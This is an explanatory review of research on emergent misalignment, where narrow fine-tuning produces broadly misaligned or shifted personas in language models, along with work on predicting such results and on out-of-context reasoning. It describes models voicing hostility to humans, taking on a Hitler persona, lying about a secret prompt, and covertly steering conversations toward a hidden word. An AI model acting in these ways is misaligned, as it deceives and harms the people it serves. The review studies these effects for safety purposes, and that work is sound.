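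In a related test in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misaligned models with pretrained models that had never had safety training. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, all seven misaligned models scored significantly differently from the pretrained model. Scores on individual questions were weakly correlated, at about 0.3. Some of the behaviour may therefore come from the pretrained model, but a simple return to pretrained behaviour doesn't explain the result.

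Low rates of misalignment are also hard to interpret because harmless data can produce them. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unpopular aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5%, respectively, counted as misaligned. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on deliberately misaligned code. A rate of 5% is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned malice from malicious examples.

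Incidental features of a dataset can also distort the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Old birds, German cities and Israeli dishes

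Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) found broad shifts after training on data with nothing harmful in it. In their best-known experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 three times over on 208 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird species and the assistant gives a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, and when asked how many states the US has, it answered 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

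In another experiment, the assistant in the training data used the German names of cities that once belonged to Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia. The trained model behaved as if it were in the Germany of the 1920s to 1940s. In a third experiment, the assistant named only Israeli foods whenever a user asked for a dish, and the trained model gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Betley and colleagues examined this model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. Features related to Israel in general had become more active, but not those related to Israeli food.

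The researchers repeated some of these experiments on open models, so the shifts aren't specific to GPT-4.1. The shifts also make it harder to explain all such results as a loss of safety training, which wouldn't by itself lead a model to describe the telegraph as new.

### The Bayesian explanation

Betley and colleagues explain the bird experiment as approximate Bayesian inference about what kind of character the assistant is. Consider three hypotheses:

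- **Modern (M):** the assistant is an ordinary present-day AI.
- **Old (O):** the assistant speaks from the 19th century on every subject.
- **Birds only (B):** the assistant speaks from the 19th century about birds and is modern otherwise.

If D is the training data, the probability of each hypothesis H after training is proportional to its likelihood times its prior:

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) × P(H).

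The likelihood quickly outweighs any reasonable prior preference for the modern persona. Suppose a modern assistant would give an archaic bird name 1% of the time and a 19th-century assistant would do so 50% of the time. Each example then favours O over M by a factor of 50. If the examples are independent, 208 of them favour O by a factor of 50²⁰⁸, or about 1,174 bits.

The likelihood can't separate O from B, however, because every training prompt asks about birds. Both hypotheses give the data the same probability, so

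P(O | D) / P(B | D) = P(O) / P(B).

Adding ten thousand more bird names would not change this ratio, so if the model generalizes to states and telegraphs, the prior must be the reason.

Betley and colleagues suggest two sources for such a prior. GPT-4.1's pretraining included many texts with 19th-century speakers and presumably none with a speaker who enters the 19th century only to name birds, so the model should have a much better representation of O than of B. Training was also short and used LoRA, so the model probably stayed close to its existing representations. B may also be more complex, in that it requires a larger change to the weights.

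The calculation explains the kind of shift better than its size. Taken literally, it would leave almost no probability on a model's old persona, but GPT-4o still gave mostly aligned answers after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Betley and colleagues rightly describe the inference as very approximate, but without knowing how good the approximation is, we can't use it to predict how often a model will give misaligned answers.

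More direct evidence for this kind of updating comes from prompts. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler as questions and answers in the prompt, with no training at all. The model identified as Hitler half the time after about six facts. After about ten it did so consistently, and its average alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The transition followed an S-shaped curve, as Bayesian updating would predict. If each fact multiplies the odds of a persona by k, the odds after n facts are

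odds(n) = odds(0) × kⁿ.

With k = 4 and even odds at six facts, the probability is 1.5% after three facts and 99.6% after ten. The experiment shows that a model can infer a persona from a handful of facts and extend it to other subjects, but not that fine-tuning works by the same process.

### Why training finds the broad solution

Explaining the result by appeal to a prior would be circular if the result were the only evidence for that prior. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for independent evidence by building a model with only the narrow behaviour and comparing it with the broadly misaligned one.

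One experiment used 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning on them produced a model that gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To confine the change to medicine, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective for Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's predictions and the original model's on questions from other fields. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The network can therefore represent the narrow behaviour, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce it.

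Turner and colleagues then compared the narrow and broad solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency:** they scaled each change to the model up and down and measured the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, on the medical data. The broad solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change.
- **Stability:** they added random noise to each change. The narrow solution's loss rose faster.
- **Continued training:** they removed the penalty and went on training the narrow model. It became broadly misaligned.

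A simplicity prior would predict the smaller change. The lower loss is odd, because in the Bayesian account both solutions fit the training data equally well. In the discussion below their post, Turner and colleagues suggest that the narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and sometimes gets this wrong. Suppose it gives the bad answer with probability 0.9 to a question it classifies as medical with certainty, and 0.01 to one it classifies as non-medical with certainty. If it assigns a question about jaw pain only a 5% chance of being medical, the probability of the bad answer is about 0.05. Its loss on that example is 4.2 bits, compared with 0.15 for a model that gives bad advice about everything with probability 0.9. A few such mistakes would be enough to make the narrow solution fit worse.

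A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the penalty gave the narrow model a second objective, and a model with two objectives usually does worse on the first. This weakens the comparison of losses, but it can't explain why the model became broadly misaligned once the penalty was removed. Zhang and colleagues also searched for narrow solutions by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. They found no run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower loss. Their search covered only one model and one dataset, and changing the learning rate schedule may be a weak way to reach a different solution.

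A result from Turner and colleagues fits the Bayesian account badly. If a dataset also contains good advice on other subjects, "always give bad advice" no longer fits it, and an ideal Bayesian learner should switch to the narrow hypothesis. But their model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of such a dataset was bad medical advice. With less than that, it learned neither the narrow nor the broad behaviour well. Other studies disagree about whether mixing in good data prevents the effect. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, which tested Qwen models of two sizes, traces much of the disagreement to the tests, because longer test prompts substantially change the measured rate of misalignment.

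### The persona selection model

Turner and colleagues' results do not explain why bad medical advice and admiration for dictators are so closely connected inside a model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a general explanation. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate the many characters in its data, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

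This account predicts that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Someone who slips flaws into a beginner's code is more likely to be malicious, whereas someone who writes flawed code for a security class is just being helpful. This explains why GPT-4o became misaligned in the original experiment but mostly didn't in the control where the user requested the flaws. It also explains why a model trained to use archaic bird names would give an outdated number of states, as a person who used those names would.

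Work on model internals supports part of this. Marks and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of misaligned versions of GPT-4o that found a feature the researchers called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions extracted early in pretraining still changed the same traits in the finished model, as one would expect if post-training draws on characters that already exist.

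Other evidence suggests there is no single evil persona. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from the internal activity of each of several fine-tuned models. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activity lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

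Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts whose internal representation was close to the training data, whereas models instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern. They take this as evidence against a general change of persona. The contrast is less clear than they suggest, because in Olmo the instruction produced almost the same pattern as fine-tuning.

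The persona selection model is compatible with several different bad characters, but this flexibility is also its main weakness. Marks and colleagues discuss cases that seem to contradict it, such as meaningless strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests, or a model that says 3 + 5 = 8 is both incorrect and correct. They attribute these to the model's limited ability to portray its character. That may be right, but if any unhumanlike behaviour can be explained as poor portrayal, few observations could refute the theory. They say they are unsure how complete the theory is.

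### Direction, breadth and content

A forecaster could be wrong about a persona shift in three separate respects. The direction is whether the model changes for better or worse, or towards the past rather than the present. The breadth is how far the change extends beyond the training subject. The content is which particular behaviours appear. The surprisal of the whole result is the sum of the surprisals of these parts:

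S = −log₂ P(direction) − log₂ P(breadth | direction) − log₂ P(content | direction, breadth).

Suppose that before the insecure-code experiment, an expert gave a probability of 0.8 that any change would be for the worse, 0.05 that a change for the worse would extend to questions unrelated to code, and 0.25 that such a broad change would include open hostility to humans. The result then had a probability of 0.01 and a surprisal of 6.6 bits, of which 0.3 come from the direction, 4.3 from the breadth and 2.0 from the content. These numbers are invented, but breadth plausibly contributed the most surprisal and direction the least. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so a change for the worse was more likely than one for the better. They had little reason to expect that training on flawed code would affect a model's choice of dinner guests.

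The bird experiment is surprising almost entirely because the generalization is so broad. Its direction is obvious from the data, and once we know that the model will act as if it were the 19th century on every subject, 38 states is an easy guess. The content of the generalization is more surprising in the dish experiment, because a general association with Israel could have shown up as an interest in its geography or music instead of a partisan stance on politics.

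Evaluators can easily overstate how broadly narrow training has changed a model. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, distinguish a general change of character from the spread of a topic or style. If a model trained on risky financial advice answers "What is your wish?" with a risky investment, it has carried its training topic into a question that allows it. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets and found many such cases among the answers that the usual judge had marked as misaligned. For example, a model trained on fantasy stories answered a question about diving safety with rambling fiction. When they told the judge what the training data were and asked it to disregard such answers, the measured rates of misalignment fell.

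Betley replied that this matters more for some claims than for others. A few clear answers are enough to show that emergent misalignment occurs, and reporting 15% instead of 5% makes little difference to that claim. But when comparing how susceptible two models are, the spread of a topic could account for the whole difference between them.

The content of the shift has had the least attention, because most studies report a single rate. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the eight usual questions. In 68% of these pairs, the shift in at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20. The largest differences were most often in deception. A developer can therefore forecast the overall rate correctly and still be unprepared for what the model does.

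### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Evans knows of no theory that predicted emergent misalignment, and a small survey the researchers ran before publication suggests that their colleagues didn't expect it either. Betley and colleagues call their Bayesian explanation of the bird experiment post hoc, and they doubt that a general predictive theory will be easy to find.

Both accounts need numbers that nobody had before the experiments. To apply the persona selection model, we ask who would write insecure code for a beginner, but a careless programmer would do so as well as a malicious one. Suppose a malicious character gives misaligned answers half the time and a careless one 2% of the time. We should then expect a misalignment rate of about 7% if we think the malicious character is 10% likely, and about 31% if we think it is 60% likely. The theory doesn't specify which probability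 to use. A forecaster could estimate such probabilities before training, for example by asking people or a pretrained model who would write a given answer, and the theory would then make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Marks and colleagues do make some predictions beyond the cases they set out to explain. For example, they predict that if developers keep a system prompt secret by training the model to say falsely that it doesn't know what the prompt says, the Assistant should become more willing to lie in general. Training it to say that it can't share the prompt shouldn't have this effect. The two training sets would be almost identical, so comparing their effects would be a good test of the theory against a rule based only on the subject of the data.

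These accounts have already helped with prevention. In inoculation prompting, developers change the training prompts to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour, so that producing it no longer implies a bad character. This extends the control in which the user asked for insecure code, and it has reduced emergent misalignment in several studies. Betley and colleagues expect that it would work on their datasets too. But the developer has to know which behaviour to ask for, and someone who trains a model on old bird names has no obvious reason to ask for answers that treat the telegraph as a recent invention.

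## What human experts expected

### The survey before publication

The best evidence that emergent misalignment surprised experts is a survey that Betley, Evans and colleagues ran before publishing the insecure-code experiment. They gave other researchers a long list of plausible experimental results, without saying which were real, and asked how surprising each one would be. Evans told 80,000 Hours that people "did not expect the result to be found".

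The mixed list kept respondents from learning the real result, which matters because people who know a result tend to overstate how predictable it was. Asking only whether training on bad code makes a model admire Nazis would have given the result away, because respondents would have guessed that something like it had happened. The other items also provide a baseline for each respondent. A rating of "very surprising" means little from someone who rates everything that way, but a rating well above the respondent's own average is informative.

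Evans calls it "a little survey", and the researchers appear not to have released the number of respondents, the rating scale or the scores. We can't tell whether nearly everyone was surprised or only a majority, or how many respondents came from the researchers' own circle. The comparison also depends on the other items and how specific each one is. "The model praises Nazis" is a narrower outcome than "the model gives more harmful answers", so it should seem less likely even to someone who expects harmful behavior.

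Even the full scores couldn't be converted to surprisals, because a rating isn't a probability. One respondent may use "very surprising" for a one in ten chance and another for one in a thousand, which correspond to surprisals of about 3.3 and 10 bits.

### A survey that would yield surprisal

To measure surprisal, the survey would have to specify the model, the data, the test questions and the scoring rule, and ask for probabilities over ranges that cover every possible result. The question might be: "We will fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant gives a beginner insecure code without mentioning the flaw. We will then ask it the attached questions, which aren't about code. What share of its answers will score below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence?" The table shows a hypothetical expert's answer.

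| Share of misaligned answers | Probability | Surprisal if it happens (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 1% to under 5% | 0.13 | 2.94 |
| 5% to under 15% | 0.04 | 4.64 |
| 15% to under 40% | 0.02 | 5.64 |
| 40% or more | 0.01 | 6.64 |

GPT-4o's rate was about 6% on the questions fixed in advance, which gives this expert a surprisal of 4.64 bits. On the eight questions the researchers selected, the rate was about 20%, and the same forecast would score 5.64 bits. Respondents therefore need to see the questions. They should also forecast the rate for a model trained on secure code. Otherwise, someone who thinks any fine-tuning ruins a model's safety would score well for the wrong reason.

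The other items on the list would need outcomes too. An invented result can serve as a distractor in a survey of ratings, but a forecast can't be scored unless someone runs the experiment. The list should therefore consist of experiments the team is going to run, including some that will probably be dull. The team could then check whether results to which an expert gives a 4% chance happen about 4% of the time.

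The researchers would also have to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose nine experts give the outcome a probability of 0.01 and a tenth gives it 0.5. Their average surprisal is 6.1 bits, but the surprisal of their average forecast, 0.059, is 4.1 bits. The higher figure describes how surprised a typical expert would be, and the lower one describes how surprised a reader would be after pooling all ten opinions. Publishing the individual forecasts would also identify the tenth expert, who may have had a useful theory.

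### The claim that the result was predictable

Some researchers who advocate simulator theory say they could have been that tenth expert. The theory, much like the later persona selection model, treats a pretrained language model as a simulator of whatever produced its training text.

On this view, an assistant that keeps putting security holes in a beginner's code, and never makes any other kind of mistake, could be a spy, a disgruntled employee, someone preparing examples for a security class, or an internet troll. A spy would try to seem helpful on other subjects, and the person preparing examples would actually be helpful, but a troll would be offensive about everything. More insecure code doesn't distinguish between these characters, so the model becomes a mixture of them, and some of its answers come from the troll.

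Simulator theory explains why only some of the answers are misaligned and why some read like jokes, which Evans also noticed. But its advocates worked out this explanation after they knew the result. One concedes that nobody guided by the theory published the experiment first, although they could have run it at least a year earlier. Betley and a collaborator told the same advocate that they had read the theory's founding essay, but the result still surprised them.

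A fair test is to look for a dated prediction from before the paper came out in February 2025. More than a year earlier, the same advocate had warned in writing that a pretrained model contains many kinds of manipulative human behaviour, and that reinforcement learning would strengthen whichever tricks won high scores. The warning rightly traced the bad behaviour to pretraining, but it mainly concerned behaviour that training rewards directly, such as flattery that graders like. Someone who fully accepted it could still have expected a model trained on insecure code to write insecure code and do nothing worse. The advocate anticipated the direction of the change and some of its content, but not clearly its breadth, which was probably the most surprising part.

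Other sceptics have long expected training to generalize in all sorts of strange ways, so one more strange case doesn't change their minds. They may be right, but the specific result can still have a high surprisal under their own predictions. Suppose they gave a probability of 0.9 to some strange and unwanted generalization, spread evenly over 50 kinds. Each kind then had a probability of 0.018, which is a surprisal of 5.8 bits. The kind that occurred was also informative, because many people who worried about misalignment had expected something alien and hard to interpret, and the insecure-code model behaved more like a cartoon villain.

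### Hindsight bias

People can be sincerely wrong about what they would have predicted. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff gave students a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups received false information. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome in light of the passage.

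Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 comparisons. In every comparison, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than students who had read only the passage. The differences ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points, with a mean of 10.8. In one version, the average probability given to a British victory was 33.8% among students who had read only the passage and 57.2% among those who had read that the British won.

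The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one version, students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Knowing the result may also be why the user's apparent inexperience now looks like the decisive detail in the insecure-code dataset.

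Fischhoff then tested whether people can ignore an outcome they already know. He told 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than the uninformed group did. In a third experiment, students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't.

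Fischhoff also describes a study of people's memories of their own forecasts, which is closer to the case of a researcher who recalls expecting emergent misalignment. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the USSR, participants estimated the probabilities of events such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

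Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success (2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations) and two failures (2024 and 2025). A related 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff examined surprise at experimental results specifically. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication of it, which succeeded with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40.

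People may also be better at ignoring a known outcome than Fischhoff found. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome first judged it with hindsight instructions and gave it an average probability of 58.85%. When they then judged it with foresight instructions, the average fell to 49.22%.

A bias of the size Fischhoff measured would make a very surprising result seem less surprising, but not obvious. On average, reading that an outcome had happened multiplied the odds people gave it by 1.96. An expert who would have given the insecure-code result a probability of 0.02 would remember giving it about 0.038, and the surprisal would fall from 5.6 bits to 4.7. Even the largest factor in the study, 3.5, would leave 3.9 bits. The effect on experts could be larger, because the least likely outcomes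 moved the most in Fischhoff's data and none of them started below 6%. Experts might also fit the outcome into a favourite theory, which his students didn't have.

People can change their minds after seeing a result without being biased. Fischhoff points out that someone who learns of another Gurkha victory may be right to raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances in the next such war. Advocates of simulator theory may likewise be right to give emergent misalignment a high probability now. If they are making a mistake, it is thinking that they already gave it that probability before the experiment.

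### Which surprises get published

The insecure-code experiment was not a random draw from the fine-tuning experiments that researchers run, because without one odd answer from the models there might have been no paper and no survey. Zvi's *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Betley's account of how it began. The team had trained the models for an earlier project on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. When the researchers asked the insecure-code models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves much lower scores, so the researchers checked whether the scores were accurate.

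Selection of this kind can make accurate forecasts look too low. Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments, and experts correctly give each a 2% chance of producing a broad change in behaviour. About 20 experiments produce one. If researchers publish 80% of those and 5% of the rest, readers see 16 broad changes among 65 papers, and will conclude that events to which experts gave a 2% chance happen about a quarter of the time.

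Selection also favours exaggerated effects, because an accident of one dataset or training run can make a result look more striking than it is. Too many groups have reproduced emergent misalignment for it to be a fluke, but *An Emergent Mirage* concludes that the effect is "considerably more brittle" than earlier work may imply, and very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. An expert who doubted in 2025 that the effect would be robust was therefore less wrong than the first results suggested. Researchers can avoid both distortions by choosing a set of experiments in advance, collecting forecasts for all of them and publishing every result.

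### Experts at a particular date

Experts learn, so an expert in January 2025 and the same person today are different predictors. A claim that a result surprised experts therefore needs the date of their expectations, just as a language model's forecast needs the model's training cut-off.

Opinion has already changed a lot. In August 2026, Li and colleagues called emergent misalignment "expected generalization". Their main evidence is that the trained model gives more harmful answers to prompts that the original model represents as closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. But distance predicts which prompts will get the worst answers if training makes the model misaligned, not whether training will do so, which is the part nobody expected in January 2025. Li and colleagues also reported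 the correlation for whichever layer of the network gave the best result, which they could identify only after training, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

Knowing one famous result can also mislead experts. Someone who used GPT-4o's 20% rate of misaligned answers to predict the rate for the eight open models that Domingues and colleagues later trained on insecure code would have guessed far too high. On average, those models gave almost no misaligned answers to the same questions. Anyone who surveys experts now should ask which of these papers they have read.

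### How well experts forecast experiments

A single unexpected result is weak evidence of how well experts forecast in general. The closest test so far of how well they predict generalization is Ye and colleagues' study, in which machine-learning researchers who had read the data did only somewhat better than guessing.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts about AI research more broadly. Each question described two ideas with the same goal, such as two methods of getting past a model's safety training, and asked which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. The ideas and results came from conference papers, and at least one idea in each pair appeared after 1 June 2024, the training cut-off of the model they tested.

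Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and assigned five to each of five topics. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement. Three of the 225 judgements were discarded because the expert had already read about both ideas. The model was a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and it could also search older papers.

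| Forecaster | Correct, out of 45 pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote was no better than a coin toss, and their other figures are weaker than they look. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time on average. The best experts scored 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose them using the same 45 pairs. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five coin-tossers would average about 69%.

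The model's lead over the experts is also uncertain. Only seven pairs separate it from the majority vote, and with 45 pairs, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. Its lead over chance is much more certain, since it was right on 77% of the 1,585 pairs in the full test set, which also covered other fields of AI. Wen and colleagues also scored the model more strictly than the experts, counting its answer as wrong if its choice changed when the two ideas were presented in the opposite order.

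The fine-tuned model's advantage seems to come from practice on known outcomes, because GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning scored close to 50%. Few researchers get to check their guesses against thousands of results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports this explanation, because fine-tuned models that were cheap to run matched or beat the leading general models on a similar task.

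Because these pairs come from published work, they may be easier or harder to predict than a researcher's everyday choices. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the model on 33 unpublished comparisons, each between a new prompting method and its baseline. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each new method. The model was right on 21 of the 33 (63.6%). This is lower than its accuracy on the published pairs, but the sample is small and covers only one kind of method.

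All these forecasts were choices between two options, so we can't calculate a surprisal from them. Experts who knew they were guessing would give each idea a probability of 0.5, and every result would score exactly one bit. They would be poor forecasters, but no result would surprise them much. A result scores five or six bits only if an expert was confident it wouldn't happen, so it matters whether experts' confidence is a good guide to their accuracy.

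*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test in which the forecaster sees two versions of a paper's abstract and has to pick the real one. Both versions have the same background and methods, but a language model has changed the results in one of them. Language models beat the human experts, and a model tuned on the neuroscience literature did better still.

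Wen and colleagues object that this is much easier than real forecasting, and note that even a small fine-tuned model gets more than 80% right. Hindsight may be part of the reason, since scientists write an abstract's opening sentences when they already know how the experiment ended, and may steer the reader towards the result. But the neuroscience study found that experts, like the models, were more often right when they were confident. If the same is true of AI researchers, asking them for probabilities would capture information that a choice between two options does not.

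## Conclusions a model draws from scattered training data

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) illustrates out-of-context reasoning by asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and telling it to answer immediately. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts from its training, Swift's birth in 1989 and Cela's prize that year, without writing either down. Researchers often can't be sure whether a model has memorized such an answer instead. One remedy is to fine-tune the model on invented facts, which also lets a predictor read exactly what the model learned from.

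### Following a description

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300 copies of a one-sentence description of each chatbot, with no examples of its answers. When given a chatbot's name and a question, the model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. They attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading.

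Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised accuracy to 17%. A harder version required the model to combine two documents. One said that a company called Latent AI made Pangolin, and the other said that Pangolin answers in German. The test prompt mentioned only Latent AI, and the best model scored 9%. Even the smallest models learned to repeat the descriptions when asked, so memory wasn't the main obstacle.

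These modest effects could still change the outcome of later training. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone, plus 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt didn't mention. After 500 steps, a model that had already trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time, while a model trained on the same data without those descriptions never learned to do so. Someone who knew only the prompt and the reward would have no reason to expect the two models to differ.

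### Cities, coins and functions

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could draw conclusions that no single training example contains, unlike in the chatbot experiments, where the training documents stated every fact outright. They gave five large cities codes such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between the coded cities and named ones. The named cities were at least 2,000 km away, and each distance included a random error of up to 200 km.

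One row of the training data might put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. Given the error and rounding in that figure, the city could be anywhere in a ring that covers about 1.8% of the Earth's surface and includes both London and Paris. The distance to a second city narrows the ring to two short arcs, and the distance to a third usually rules out one of them.

After training on about 5,000 rows per city, the models named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten runs. To check that the models weren't just answering "Paris" whatever the code, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often they gave the same answer for the other codes. The models did consistently better than this baseline. They could also use what they had learned to pick a common local food from five options, where the other four came from neighbouring countries. They gave the right option a probability of 57%,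 compared with 20% for guessing.

The result depends on the choice of cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. Yet it could tell London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul, so the likely cause is a prior preference for famous cities rather than imprecise distances. A person who read every row of the training data would have worked out that the city was Ankara and wrongly predicted that the model would give that answer.

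In the coin experiment, each row gave the result of a single flip of one of four coins. Two were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time in half the runs and 80% in the other half. GPT-4 did well at identifying which side a biased coin favoured and at distinguishing biased coins from fair ones. GPT-3.5 did better than chance at the first task but couldn't do the second.

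Neither model was good at stating the exact bias. When asked to choose between 0.7 and 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, but those trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly. Treutlein and colleagues could use this difference to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Even an ideal observer needs at least 122 flips to tell the two biases apart with 90% reliability, so the models must have combined information from many rows. After training on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they also predicted heads more than 90% of the time, an exaggeration that a person who had counted the flips would not have expected.

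The third experiment gave 19 simple functions random six-letter names and trained GPT-3.5 mainly on single inputs and outputs. The model could then write a Python definition for most of the simpler functions. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, although models usually fail to reverse facts they have learned in one direction. But the results were erratic. The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3 instead. Treutlein and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the random names and experimental noise, but nobody could have used these to predict which function would fail.

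Evans, who worked on these experiments, had informally asked alignment researchers whether models could do this kind of reasoning, and for most of the results they said no.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 relevant training rows in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions without fine-tuning. On average, fine-tuning did better than prompting in all five experiments. With the rows in the prompt, the model did no better than the baseline on cities and essentially failed on coins. It also failed on a puzzle about hidden zeros and ones, where each row shows only whether the sum of a few of them is odd or even. It beat the baseline on functions, and prompting did better than fine-tuning on some tests, such as applying one function to the output of another.

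The comparison favours fine-tuning in several ways. The fine-tuned models saw thousands of relevant rows, though increasing the number of rows in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference. Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks to show what training can do, and they didn't let the prompted model reason in writing. A model allowed to do so could probably locate a city from a few distances. With the city rows in the prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but still worse than a fine-tuned model.

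Prompting can need far less data than fine-tuning when the facts point to something familiar. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts that fit Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, and the model took on Hitler's identity and political views. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans said that about 70 facts were enough in one variation and that fewer might work. In Berczi and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 70B needed only about ten such facts in its prompt. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

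### Models that describe their own behaviour

A model can also draw conclusions about itself. In 2025 Betley, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned models to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option, without labelling the options as risky or safe. When asked to describe its attitude to such choices, a model trained to pick the risky options answered "risk-seeking".

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the test on open models. A Gemma model trained on risky choices described itself correctly every time, and a Qwen model trained on insecure code did so in 82% to 85% of answers. Another Gemma model learned to steer conversations until the other person said a secret word. Its answers revealed the word 56% to 72% of the time, depending on the word and the training method. For comparison, they gave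 models the internal change learned from a different task, such as using the change from risky choices to answer questions about code, and the rate fell to between 10% and 22%.

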